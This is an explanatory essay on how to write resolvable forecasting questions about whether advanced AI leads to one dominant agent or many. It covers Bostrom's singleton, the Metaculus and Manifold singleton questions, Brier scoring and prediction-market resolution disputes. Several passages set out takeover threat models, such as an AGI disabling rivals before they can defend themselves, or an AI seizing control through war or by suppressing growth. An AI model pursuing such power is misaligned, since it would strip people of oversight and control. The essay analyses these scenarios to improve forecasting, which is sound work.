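# Forecasting one AI versus many: how to write questions that can be resolved

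## The claim of one AI or many, and the parts of a forecasting question

Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence will lead to one dominant agent or many. In a unipolar outcome, one agent or unified group holds decisive power. In a multipolar outcome, several independent agents hold power and none can overrule the others. The difference matters for safety work because a unipolar outcome depends almost entirely on the dominant system's values, while a multipolar one also depends on bargaining, rivalry and war among the agents.

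Forecasting could make the disagreement more precise. On a forecasting platform or prediction market, people put probabilities on future events and earn a score or a payout when someone settles the outcome. This requires a question that someone can settle, and most statements about one AI or many are too vague for that.

### Singletons and decisive advantage

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

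A singleton doesn't have to be an AI. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. Shared values could also produce a singleton. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count the cultures and their values together as one agency. The same applies to a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour each other. A singleton can also contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, so a world with a billion separate AI systems might or might not be a singleton.

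Bostrom adds that a superintelligent singleton could enforce only a few background conditions and make its presence "virtually undetectable" in daily life, which would make it hard to check whether one exists. The singleton hypothesis, which Bostrom thinks is more likely true than not, holds that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Because the hypothesis sets no deadline, no event short of extinction could refute it.

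One AI might take control through a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Even with the historical record available, people have disagreed about whether past advantages were decisive. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, which Katja Grace opened with *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a participant named Joshua Fox offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example, because in both cases a few hundred men with better technology beat millions. Others objected that disease, hostage-taking and large numbers of local rebels explained much of the Spanish success. Years later the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI taking over the world would have local help too. Fox also proposed the United States just after the Second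 World War, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another participant answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) gives a stricter definition, in which an agent has a decisive strategic advantage when it has effective countermeasures against all possible moves by its opponents. This is more precise, but most of those moves will never happen, and an observer would have to guess whether the countermeasures would have worked.

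Takahashi also splits the usual two outcomes into four. The first is a singleton. In the second, a multipolar scenario, a singleton remains technically possible, but treaties or other outside factors hold the agents back. In the third, an "ecosystem" scenario, limits on performance stop every agent short of decisive advantage, and many interdependent systems keep running because society can no longer switch them off. In the fourth, machines never learn to operate without human instructions. A Yes/No question about a singleton would resolve No in any of the last three. By Takahashi's account, a multipolar world differs from an ecosystem of superintelligences only in whether some agent could still gain the decisive advantage, so the two might look identical on any given day.

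### Who expects one and who expects many

Bostrom points to a long historical trend, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and extrapolates it to a single top-level agency. Support for creating such an agency might also grow because it could end arms races and other coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. Or one group could gain a decisive lead in AI and use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

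Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, is the best-known source of a narrower story, in which an AI improves itself, becomes vastly smarter than every other system, and takes all the power. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who doubts this story, called it "AI monotheism" in a keynote in San Diego in December 2025, and called the alternative "AI polytheism". Millidge argues that runaway self-improvement needs returns to intelligence that do not shrink, while most returns in the real world do. Millidge also draws on ecology, where a species that does very well puts pressure on others to evolve counters to it, which reduces its advantage. Political coalitions limit a would-be ruler in a similar way. Millidge says that being more powerful than all rivals combined takes far more than being more powerful than any one of them. The researcher Matthew Barnett also doubts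 that many AI systems would coordinate as one agent.

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein reduce part of the dispute to an inequality. In the simplest model of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) wants to disable its rivals before they can defend themselves. Write AT for the time it needs to plan and carry out an attack, DT for the time the next AGI needs to prepare a defence, and LT for the lag between the two. If both take the same time TT to become capable of acting, the attack can come at TT + AT, and the defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. TT cancels, and the outcome is unipolar when

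AT < LT + DT.

With normally distributed times, an average lag of 60, attack time of 6 and defence time of 3 (in the same units) make a unipolar outcome almost certain. Changing the lag to 15 and the attack time to 30 lowers its probability to about 0.003. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards values that favour a single winner, although they think a multipolar outcome would be safer for humanity. These probabilities apply only if at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI exists, so a person who expects no such system could accept either of them.

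The two camps also overlap. Suppose a world republic licensed and policed a thousand AI developers, and no AI could defy it. That would fit Bostrom's forecast but contradict the story of the runaway machine. Millidge could also fairly cite the thousand competing AIs as support for his view.

### What to count, and when

*Which variables are most important for predicting and influencing how AI goes?*, a thread on the Alignment Forum, summarises polarity as the question of whether one organisation or many will control transformative AI systems. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Kokotajlo wrote the thread's fuller entry on polarity and listed what a more precise version of the question would have to settle.

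Several organisations might all be in one political bloc, such as the United States, or they might be spread across the United States, China, Russia and India. Humans might form a single faction while the AIs split into camps, or the AIs might be united and the humans divided. Whether the answer is "one" or "many" therefore depends heavily on the unit being counted. If the world moves from one arrangement to another, the question becomes which one holds "in the crucial period".

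| Imagined world | Organisations | Political blocs | AIs | Singleton in Bostrom's sense? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three American companies run rival AIs; the US government can overrule them and every other state | many | one | many | yes |
| One company's model does the work everywhere, but rival states each direct their own copies | one | many | unclear | no |
| Rival states and companies remain, but their AIs act together and can overrule all of them | many | many | one | yes |
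| Companies in three countries run competing AIs, and nobody can overrule the others | many | many | many | no |

All the readings agree only in the last world. The "unclear" entry is there because copies of the same AI could be counted as one AI or as many. The thread groups many copies with a single AI when it considers homogeneity, a separate variable for whether developers train all transformative systems in the same way. That grouping is reasonable if the worry is a shared flaw in training, but less so if the worry is who holds power, because two copies of a model can work for enemies. Millidge also suggests that AIs might be able to merge with one another, in which case "agent" would be a matter of degree and there would be no definite number of agents.

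The period is as hard to define as the unit. To mark when AI matters most, Kokotajlo prefers the first potential point of no return that AI brings about. Strategists have good reason to care about that moment, but people might recognise it only long afterwards, if at all, so a question writer needs a date or an event that everyone can see.

### The Emerj survey

The AI market research company Emerj left these matters open when it asked 32 AI researchers with doctorates whether AI would unite or fragment as it develops. Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* reports that about 58% expected it to stay fragmented, 21% expected it to unite, and 21% answered neither or both. The survey dates from early 2019. *The Singularity Called* (2019), a blog post of 18 February, reports that Emerj had just released the part on timelines, and AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* (2024)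 also dates the survey to 2019.

The sample is small, and some of the researchers may not have answered this question, since the shares fit 24 answers (14, 5 and 5) better than 32. Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* warns that the people who replied may have been unusually inclined to expect a singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence.

The answers would be just as hard to score with a larger sample, because Emerj set no deadline and its descriptions of the two outcomes overlap. It describes a united world as one where a unifying intelligence orchestrates the other AIs, and a fragmented world as one where AIs have competing goals or completely separate AIs handle different kinds of task. A central system that directs a thousand specialised ones could count as either.

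The respondents answered different questions. Roger Schank, who was on the fragmentation side, said that AI had always been about building specialised intelligences, such as a program for handicapping horse races. By that definition, AI was already fragmented in 2019. James Hughes thought a Chinese government AI was unlikely to merge with Google's, which is a point about states and companies. Charles Martin expected fragmentation first and possibly unification later, so the answer would depend on the year. Emerj classed Eyal Amir's answer as unification because he predicted a winner-takes-all market that leaves "only large companies to play", although that market would still have more than one company. The 58% figure reflects the mood among a few researchers in 2019, and there will be no way to determine whether they were right.

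### The parts of a forecasting question

A question that people can score has a headline, resolution criteria, a source, a deadline, a resolver and a rule for voiding the question. The *FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus gives detailed rules for most of these parts and includes examples of the platform's own questions that went wrong.

The headline is the short sentence that everybody reads, and the resolution criteria are the written rules that decide the answer. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand the question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. The criteria have to stand alone, because Metaculus ignores the background text when it resolves a question unless the criteria are too incomplete to use without it. They also have to match the headline. One question was about whether Russia would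 order a "general mobilization" by the start of 2023, but the criteria defined the term differently from common usage. Russia then ordered a partial mobilization, there was no good way to resolve the question from its text, and Metaculus cancelled it.

The resolution source is the publication or dataset that supplies the evidence, and it can disappear. Metaculus once relied on a Microsoft report for the average cost of a ransomware kit in 2022, but Microsoft left the figure out of that year's edition. By default Metaculus may switch to an equivalent source, but it found none.

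Metaculus gives each question an opening date, a closing date for forecasts and a date when it expects an answer. The last date is often a guess and isn't binding, so the question's text has to state the period that counts. "Before 2010" means before the first moment of 1 January 2010 in Coordinated Universal Time, and Metaculus advises writers to use "before" instead of "by", which is vaguer.

The resolver applies the criteria. On Metaculus only the administrators can do this, while some markets leave it to the question's author or to a vote.

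Voiding a question means cancelling it so that no forecast on it counts. Metaculus voids a question by resolving it as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, or by annulling it when the facts are clear but the question is defective. For example, Metaculus chose Ambiguous for the question of whether at least 100 Russian soldiers would enter Kyiv in 2022. Some had entered, probably more than 100, but the administrators could find no clear evidence of the number.

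Some questions can realistically resolve in only one direction. Metaculus had a question on whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A credible news report could have established Yes, but to establish No, the administrators would have had to search through events that journalists rarely cover, or treat a lack of reports as proof. Forecasters who notice this problem learn to raise their probability of Yes, because the only other likely outcome is that the question is voided, which doesn't hurt their scores. Metaculus therefore voids these questions even if the event occurs. A question about a singleton that might be hiding has a similar problem. A public takeover could resolve it as Yes, but life continuing as normal would be weak evidence for No.

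A question's format can separate some of the matters that Kokotajlo listed. A Metaculus question group puts several questions on one page and scores each separately, so organisations, blocs and AIs can each have their own question. Multiple choice works when exactly one of the listed outcomes must happen. A conditional pair links two Yes/No questions, for instance whether AGI will exist before some date and whether a single company will then control it. If the condition fails, Metaculus annuls the forecasts that depended on it. This format would suit the probability that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want, though someone would still have to define AGI. Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold have each hosted a question on an AI singleton, and both questions required these choices.

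### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts can quickly check a draft question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows the whole future, including every document and conversation, but has no special knowledge of what the author had in mind. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it at once, without asking what the author meant.

Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and it fails the clairvoyant test. Metaculus prefers to ask what score the United States will receive in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050, which a clairvoyant could look up. Emerj's question fails the test badly because it doesn't specify which AIs it covers, which year it refers to, or whether a cartel counts as united.

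A claim can include an exact number and still be impossible to resolve. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) invited readers of an online forum to agree or disagree that multipolar worlds will compete away more than 90% of the value that would otherwise survive. The threshold is exact, but value has no agreed unit, and the comparison is with a world that will not exist. One respondent, Ozzie Gooen, wrote that a 90% loss measured against one's own ideal was a question about values and had little to do with polarity. Another objected that "will" is not "could", and Tidmarsh had to explain how to read the scale. The purpose of the poll was to find out where opinion lay, and a loose statement may be good enough for that.

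A question must pass the clairvoyance test, but the resolver won't be all-knowing. Metaculus could not count the soldiers in Kyiv, and a resolver would not know whether a hidden singleton was running the world. A question writer therefore also has to ask what evidence will be public on the resolution date and who will have produced it.

### The Brier score

Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns each forecast into a number. The simplest common one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. For a Yes/No question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0, so a lower score is better.

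Take a forecast of 0.33 that AI will produce a unipolar outcome, on some agreed definition. If the answer is Yes, the score is (1 − 0.33)², or about 0.45. If it is No, the score is 0.33², or about 0.11. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a permanent fifty-fifty scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both answers, which doubles all these figures.)

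Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 0.33 expects a score of about 0.22 from forecasting 0.33. Lowering the forecast to 0.10 to look bold worsens the expected score to about 0.27. A single result reveals little about a forecaster's skill, because events given a sensible forecast of 0.33 should still happen a third of the time. It takes many resolved questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones, and a claim about the final shape of the world supplies at most one.

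Loose wording also distorts forecasts, because they are scored against the resolver's verdict. Suppose a forecaster thinks a singleton has a 2% chance of emerging before the deadline, but the criteria are so vague that the forecaster also expects the resolver to have a 10% chance of getting the answer wrong, in either direction. The forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting the chance of a Yes resolution, which is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1, or just under 12%. More than four fifths of that figure comes from the chance that the resolver answers Yes by mistake.

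## Two existing questions on an AI singleton, at Metaculus and Manifold

The singleton question at Metaculus resolves based on a share of the world economy, and the one at Manifold resolves based on the order in which events happen. Because the tests differ, one person could consistently believe both forecasts, 33% at Metaculus and 64% at Manifold.

### The Metaculus question

Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) opened on 10 November 2023, closes to new forecasts on 1 January 2035 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2050. The headline contrasts a singleton with a multipolar world. Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted the criteria in an online comment. The question resolves Yes if, within five years of the deployment of the first transformative AI, more than half of world economic output "can be attributed to the single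 most powerful AI system", and No otherwise. An AI counts as transformative if it brings economic growth to 20–30% a year.

The growth figure comes from an analogy with the industrial revolution, when growth in world output rose about tenfold, from roughly 0.1% a year to 1%. The world economy now grows at 2–3% a year, so another tenfold rise would bring growth to 20–30% a year. At those rates the economy would double in about two and a half to four years.

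Economists already estimate the size of the world economy, so a resolver who uses output as the test can rely on their figures and doesn't have to judge who rules the world.

When the Metaculus question had 54 forecasters, the community forecast was 50%, with a displayed range of 17% to 74%. It was 33% when the question had 59 forecasters. Only five people had joined in between, so the fall was probably due largely to earlier forecasters changing their minds, or to the extra weight Metaculus gives recent forecasts. Pfau reported 45% in a reply to a post of 1 August 2024.

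The forecast is much lower for a similar Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024), which stood at 3% with 58 forecasters and a range of 1% to 14%. It had earlier stood at 7% with 32 forecasters (the mean was 14.1%, so a minority had given much higher numbers). If one AI system produced more than half of world output, its developer would normally dominate the world economy, so the 33% and 3% forecasts are hard to reconcile.

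Differences between the questions explain part of the gap. The dominant system might belong to a state rather than a company, be free to download, or answer to nobody. The company question also counts five years from the arrival of AGI, and it is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2036. In mid-2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI was 8 November 2030. Five years after that is less than two months before the scheduled resolution date, so on that forecast there is nearly an even chance that the five years won't be up in time. This timing accounts for a factor of about two, but the gap is elevenfold. Some people may have answered the headline of the singleton question and paid little attention to the 50% test.

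### The Manifold market

Manifold's *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* takes its claim from a list of predictions by Jacy Anthis, a social scientist who co-founded the Sentience Institute. The claim is that there will be only one superintelligence, an AI vastly more capable than humans, for long enough that it becomes "more powerful than any single government". The market closes in 2300. Its price was 64%, and its 18 traders had exchanged a total of 321 units of play money. Manifold was offering newcomers 1,000 units each, so a single new user could have moved the price a long way.

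The market's creator decides the outcome, taking clarifications from Anthis into account. The aim is for Anthis to feel comfortable betting at the probability Anthis really believes. Anthis had already bet on Yes, and so had a small stake in the outcome.

In the comments, the user firstuserhere asked whether the market was about the winner of a race or about a race with only one serious entrant. Anthis answered by listing the events that matter: the creation of the first superintelligence, its overtaking of governments, and the creation of another superintelligence. The market resolves Yes if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before another one exists. The result of a race between superintelligences doesn't affect the resolution, because such a race can begin only once there is more than one, and by then the answer is already settled.

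This resembles the inequality of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in which the outcome is unipolar when AT < LT + DT. But the Manifold market leaves out DT, the time a rival needs to prepare its defence. Suppose the second AI appears 5 months after the first and needs 3 more months to defend itself, while the first needs 6 months to disable its rivals and overtake the governments. The first AI wins, because 6 is less than 5 + 3. The market still resolves No, because the second AI already existed by then.

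The commenters also disagreed about what counts as a superintelligence. The user firstuserhere thought there could be several kinds, each far beyond humans in its own set of fields, but none broad enough to become a singleton. Anthis replied that only general systems should count, because if vast superiority in one field were enough, the market would need ad hoc exceptions to exclude existing AIs. Anthis accepted that superintelligences could differ and that specialisation affects the odds. One commenter described ChatGPT as less than twenty weeks old, which dates that part of the thread to April 2023 or earlier.

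The user firstuserhere then objected that it is very hard to measure which fields a system can handle if you don't understand its internals, and recalled that the Go program AlphaGo had played moves that looked like blunders and still won. The definition of superintelligence matters for the market because a second system would probably meet a looser definition sooner, leaving the first less time to overtake the governments.

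The distant closing date also makes the price a weak signal. A trader who thinks Yes has a 40% chance and buys No at 36 cents on the dollar has an expected gain of 67%, but that is only about 0.2% a year if the market runs until 2300. The creator of Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* chose 2150 because 2050 might be too early for a correct answer, and admitted that both dates are too late for anyone betting for profit. Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* also runs to 2150, and its creator calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". One commenter there joked that if AI produced a dystopia, the market would be forced to resolve in favour of the option in which AIs are benevolent gods. A real singleton could put the same pressure on whoever resolves a question about it.

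### Attributing output to one system

Pfau guessed that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus, and two thirds of those on Manifold, are ambiguous enough to shift Pfau's own probability by more than 10%. The Metaculus singleton question is probably that ambiguous, because its answer could change with the interpretation of "attributed", "single system" or "most powerful" in its test.

Official statistics divide output by country, industry and type of income, but not by the software that helped produce it. Suppose the world economy produces 100 units, 70 of them from firms that use one AI model for nearly all their work. These firms pay the model's developer 10 units in fees. If the model vanished, they would switch to a rival's model and world output would fall by 5 units. The model's share is 70% by the work it does, 10% by what its owner earns, and 5% by what the world would lose without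 it. Only the 70% figure would resolve the question Yes. Shares measured by loss can also add up to more than 100%, because losing any one of several inputs, such as electricity, would remove most of the world's output.

A resolver might instead credit AI with all the growth since its deployment. After five years at 20%, output is 1.2⁵, or about 2.49, times its starting level, so growth accounts for 60% of the final year's output. If one system caused all of that growth, its share would pass the 50% mark. If it caused 70% of the growth and rival systems caused the rest, its share would be 42%. If growth instead stays at 3% for two years after deployment and then runs at 20% for three, it accounts for only 45% of the final year's output, and the answer is No even if one system caused all of it.

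Manifold's *Will we have near-complete automation of the world economy before 2035?* has a more practical rule for a similar problem. It resolves Yes if at least one authoritative economic analysis or high-quality scholarly article gives strong evidence that machines or their owners contribute 90% of world output, and No if no such evidence appears by the deadline. This rule tells the resolver what to look for, but it doesn't settle which method to use. In the imaginary economy above, one economist could publish the 70% figure and another the 10% figure in the same year. Since one article is enough, the method that gives the higher figure would determine the resolution.

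"Single system" is unclear because developers sell models in several sizes, replace them often, and let customers adapt them. One company's products might account for half of world output over the five years without any one version ever reaching half. It is also unclear whether many copies of a model count as one agent, since that depends on how they behave as well as on who made them.

"Most powerful" adds a separate condition, because the strongest system may not be the one that does the most work. In another comment, Pfau pointed out that a company with a leading model will want to sell whichever version makes the most profit, which will generally be a distilled one (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one). Suppose the small version produces 60% of world output while the original stays in the laboratory and produces 1%. On a literal reading the answer is No, because the most powerful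 system produces almost nothing. It would be simpler to ask whether any one system accounts for more than half of output.

### If the trigger never comes

The singleton question on Metaculus depends on a transformative AI being deployed. Other forecasts on the platform suggest that this might not happen even if AI becomes very capable. In mid-2026, the median forecast of 35 Metaculus forecasters for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.41%, with a range of 3.38% to 11.6%. Even the top of that range is well below 20%.

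Growth is also a poor sign of power. An AI could take control in a war that wrecks most of the economy, or it could hold growth down to keep resources away from potential rivals. Either AI would be a singleton without setting off the trigger. A looser version of the growth definition counts an AI as transformative if it would raise growth to 20–30% were people to use it wherever it was profitable. A system could then qualify while actual growth stayed low, but someone would have to estimate what growth would have been with that wider use.

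Question writers can do three things when a trigger fails: resolve the question as No, void it, or keep waiting. The choice changes what the forecast means. Take a forecaster who gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving in time, and a Yes a 33% chance if it does arrive. If the question resolves No without the trigger, the right forecast is

0.40 × 0.33 ≈ 0.13.

If the platform voids the question, the right forecast is 0.33. The "No otherwise" in the wording Pfau quoted suggests the lower figure. On that reading, consider a forecaster who agrees with the community's 33% and gives the trigger a 40% chance. That forecaster must believe that, if transformative AI arrives, there is about an 83% chance that one system will take over half the economy, which very few people would say if asked directly.

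Voiding gives a cleaner conditional probability, but the trigger can still distort the result. Suppose a singleton has a probability of 0.2, and growth reaches 20% in 30% of singleton worlds and 60% of the others. Among the worlds where the trigger happens, the share with a singleton is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.06 / 0.54 ≈ 0.11.

Even a question with a perfect test for a singleton would then show 11%, because voiding removes a larger share of the worlds with a singleton than of the worlds without one.

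If transformative AI arrives after 1 January 2045, waiting five years to resolve the question would take it past the scheduled resolution date. That date isn't binding, so the administrators could hold the question open, but forecasters might wait decades for a score. People could also disagree about when the five years began. Statisticians publish growth figures after the fact, and by the time growth reaches 20%, several developers may have released systems that could have caused it. Choosing a system released six months earlier would end the five years six months sooner, which could change the answer.

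The Manifold market also has a trigger, the creation of the first superintelligence. A developer might keep that system or a second one secret, and then outsiders couldn't be sure of the order of events.

### Six test worlds

You can test whether a question measures what its author meant by imagining several outcomes and resolving the question in each. In all six worlds below, developers deployed the first transformative AI five years ago, growth has passed 20% a year, and everyone knows the facts. Output counts as an AI's own if the AI did the work.

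1. **Ruler.** One AI can overrule every government and every other AI. It concentrates on keeping control, while thousands of unrelated systems produce nearly everything.
2. **Supplier.** One firm's model, which is also the most powerful, does 60% of the world's work. The firm pays taxes and obeys the courts, and governments can shut the model down.
3. **Shared model.** Rival states and companies each run their own copies of the most powerful model. Together the copies do 60% of the world's work, but each serves its owner, and no owner can overrule the rest.
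4. **Pact.** Several AIs with rival makers sign an agreement that they can enforce on each other and on everyone else. None of them does more than 30% of the work.
5. **One state.** A single government controls all the AIs, and no other state can resist it. It uses a dozen different models, none of which does more than 30% of the work.
6. **Competition.** Several AIs from different developers compete. None does more than 30% of the work, and none can overrule the others.

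The ruler, pact and one-state worlds each have a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The pact world is the most debatable. Takahashi, for instance, uses "multipolar" for a world in which treaties restrain the agents. The pact world counts here because the parties can enforce the agreement on everyone, including themselves. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* supports counting the one-state world, since its example of a unipolar outcome is one nation that gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to take control.

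| Test world | Singleton? | Metaculus | Manifold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruler | yes | No | Yes if it overtook the governments before a second superintelligence existed, otherwise No |
| Supplier | no | Yes | No |
| Shared model | no | Yes if the copies count as one system, otherwise No | No, unless the creator treats the copies as one and adds up their power |
| Pact | yes | No | No |
| One state | yes | No | No |
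| Competition | no | No | No, unless the first superintelligence had overtaken every government before its rivals appeared |

The Metaculus question resolves No in all three worlds with a singleton. It is certain to resolve Yes only in the supplier world, where an ordinary company sells a very popular product. These worlds were deliberately chosen as hard cases, and the question does better in easier ones. It would correctly resolve Yes if an AI both ruled the world and did most of the world's work, which could well be how Yudkowsky's story of a runaway AI ends.

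*The need for multi-agent experiments* (Martín Soto, 2024) argues for studying how multiple AIs would interact, and claims that nobody could justify ruling out a multipolar scenario. Pfau replied that the 45% on Metaculus agreed with this claim. The claim may well be right, but the forecast supports it only weakly, because the other 55% covers every No, including the ruler, pact and one-state worlds, none of which is multipolar.

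The Manifold market's resolution depends on what happens along the way as well as on how the world ends up. It resolves No if an AI defeats four rival superintelligences and then rules forever, because the rivals existed first. If an AI overtakes every government and a competitor catches up a month later, the market resolves Yes, even if the world stays multipolar from then on. Being more powerful than any single government is also much easier than being more powerful than all of them together.

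Copies are a bigger problem for this market than for the Metaculus question. Developers usually run many copies of a model at once. If a second copy counts as a second superintelligence, the first has only moments to overtake the governments, and the market resolves No in almost every possible future. In the one-state world, an AI under a government's control isn't more powerful than that government, so the market resolves No even though the government and its AIs can overrule everybody else.

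A question about governments wouldn't fill that gap. Metaculus' *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* stood at 6% with 145 forecasters. It could resolve No if one state controlled all the AIs but left other countries to run their own schools and courts, and it would resolve Yes if a world republic formed without any help from AI.

### How a price can match for the wrong reasons

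A forecast on a flawed question can equal the probability of a singleton by coincidence. Suppose the chance of a singleton is 0.2, and a question resolves Yes in 60% of the worlds with a singleton and in 10% of the worlds without one. The probability of a Yes is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20.

In a hundred equally likely futures, the cases would fall as follows.

| | Resolves Yes | Resolves No | Total |
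| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singleton | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No singleton | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The price and the chance of a singleton are both 20% because the 8 wrong Yes results happen to cancel the 8 wrong No results. But 40% of the probability of a Yes comes from worlds without a singleton, so someone who learned only that the question had resolved Yes should put the chance of a singleton at 60%. Someone who learned only that it had resolved No should still put the chance at 10%.

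The match also disappears as soon as opinions change. If the two error rates stay the same and *s* is the probability of a singleton, the price is 0.1 + 0.5*s*, so doubling *s* from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the price only from 20% to 30%.

With these invented error rates, the fall in the Metaculus forecast from 50% to 33% would mean that the probability of a singleton had dropped from 80% to 46%. But a forecast of 33% is also consistent with a singleton probability of 20%, if the question resolves Yes in 26% of the worlds without one. Readers can't distinguish these two cases from the forecast alone. A forecaster might have lowered a number because a singleton seemed less likely, or because, after rereading the criteria, a popular product seemed less likely to reach half of world output.

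Scores suffer as well. In this example, someone who always forecasts 0.20 has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Now take someone who knows for certain whether there will be a singleton but can't predict how the resolver will apply the criteria. That person's best forecasts are 0.6 in the singleton worlds and 0.1 in the others, and the expected score is

0.2 × (0.6 × 0.4) + 0.8 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.048 + 0.072 = 0.12.

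Perfect knowledge of the thing the question is supposed to be about removes only a quarter of the expected error.

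## Disputed market resolutions and what caused them

No one will know for decades how well the wording of the two singleton questions works. Markets on elections, clothing and company filings settle much sooner, and some have ended in disputes that writers of AI questions can learn from.

*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) reports 1,634 disputes among 529,408 markets, or 0.31%. Disputes are least common where the source publishes a number and most common where somebody has to interpret media coverage. The rate is 1.64% for markets on whether a public figure or news outlet will mention a particular word. A question about who holds decisive power would need a lot of interpretation.

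### Who decides the result

On Polymarket, people use cryptocurrency to buy shares in an outcome. A share pays $1 if the market resolves that way and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. Each market has a title and a set of written rules, and only the rules count. Polymarket settles most markets through UMA, a separate system run by the holders of a cryptocurrency of the same name:

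1. Anyone can propose a result by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone else can dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market pays out, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A dispute starts a second round with a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the decision goes to a vote.
4. Both sides present evidence in UMA's online chat channels for 24 to 48 hours.
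5. Holders of the UMA token vote for about 48 hours.

A disputed market takes a total of four to six days to resolve. Voters first commit to a secret choice and reveal it later, as *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains, and those in the minority lose tokens. The forecasting column *Mantic Monday* compares this to a beauty contest in which the judges win by picking the most popular contestant. A voter who thinks the answer is Yes but expects most others to vote No does better by voting No. When the facts are clear, voters can expect each other to vote for the truth, but otherwise they look for some other signal of what the majority will do.

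Polymarket often supplies that signal by adding a note headed "Additional context" to a market after trading has begun. The note is not allowed to change the question's basic intent, and voters only have to consider it. But the financial firm Galaxy (2026) says that UMA voters treat these notes as binding and have never overturned one.

Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, has a much shorter procedure in which a staff member decides whether events meet the criteria. On Metaculus, administrators decide, but moderators also review each question before it opens and often send vague ones back for heavy editing.

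### Venezuela's election in 2024

After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the national electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner. The opposition published figures showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won, and many outside observers found these more credible. Polymarket's market on the winner named "official information from Venezuela" as its primary source, but its rules also mentioned a consensus of credible reporting, which disagreed with the official result.

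Traders had bet about $3.5 million while the dispute was under way, and $6.15 million by the end. Those who favoured Maduro said that the word "primary" settled the matter. They argued that the market was about who would win according to official sources, not who deserved to win or who would end up as president. Others replied that "official information" was unclear, because after the 2018 election Venezuela's National Assembly had refused to recognise Maduro's victory and backed someone else as president.

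Maduro's price fell from 84% to 63% during the dispute, probably because the US government said it believed González had won. The US government was not a Venezuelan source, but its statement gave traders evidence about how the resolution vote might go. The market resolved to González on 6 August.

Manifold had avoided the problem by stating that its market would resolve to whoever the electoral council declared the winner, which was Maduro. Metaculus had referred to the council's official results "or other credible sources", which is nearly as ambiguous as Polymarket's wording. Its administrators also chose Maduro, the opposite of Polymarket's resolution on the same facts.

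The question writers could have anticipated this, since the United Nations had already found that the 2018 election fell short of minimal standards. An official source is a poor choice when one of the contestants controls it. A question on whether one government or AI has taken control of the world could have the same flaw, because the winner might control the official statistics.

### Zelensky's suit in 2025

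Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, dressed mostly in military clothing and had vowed not to wear a suit until the war ended. Polymarket ran a series of markets on whether he would wear one. *Mantic Monday* puts the total bets at over $100 million, while Galaxy gives $237 million for the suit market. Figures like these usually measure trading volume, which counts a share each time it is traded, so they overstate how much traders could lose.

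Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions* uses the market on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July as its example of an undefined term. The market's rules did not define "suit", and some traders thought any formal-looking outfit should qualify, while others would accept only a traditional Western jacket and trousers.

The question of whether Zelensky had worn a suit first came up when he wore a dark jacket to the Pope's funeral. Most news organisations didn't call it a suit, and the UMA voters decided that it wasn't one. Over the next few months he wore other borderline outfits, and journalists began to call them suits. The voters were supposed to follow both their earlier decisions and the media consensus, which now conflicted. They switched sides several times before settling on No.

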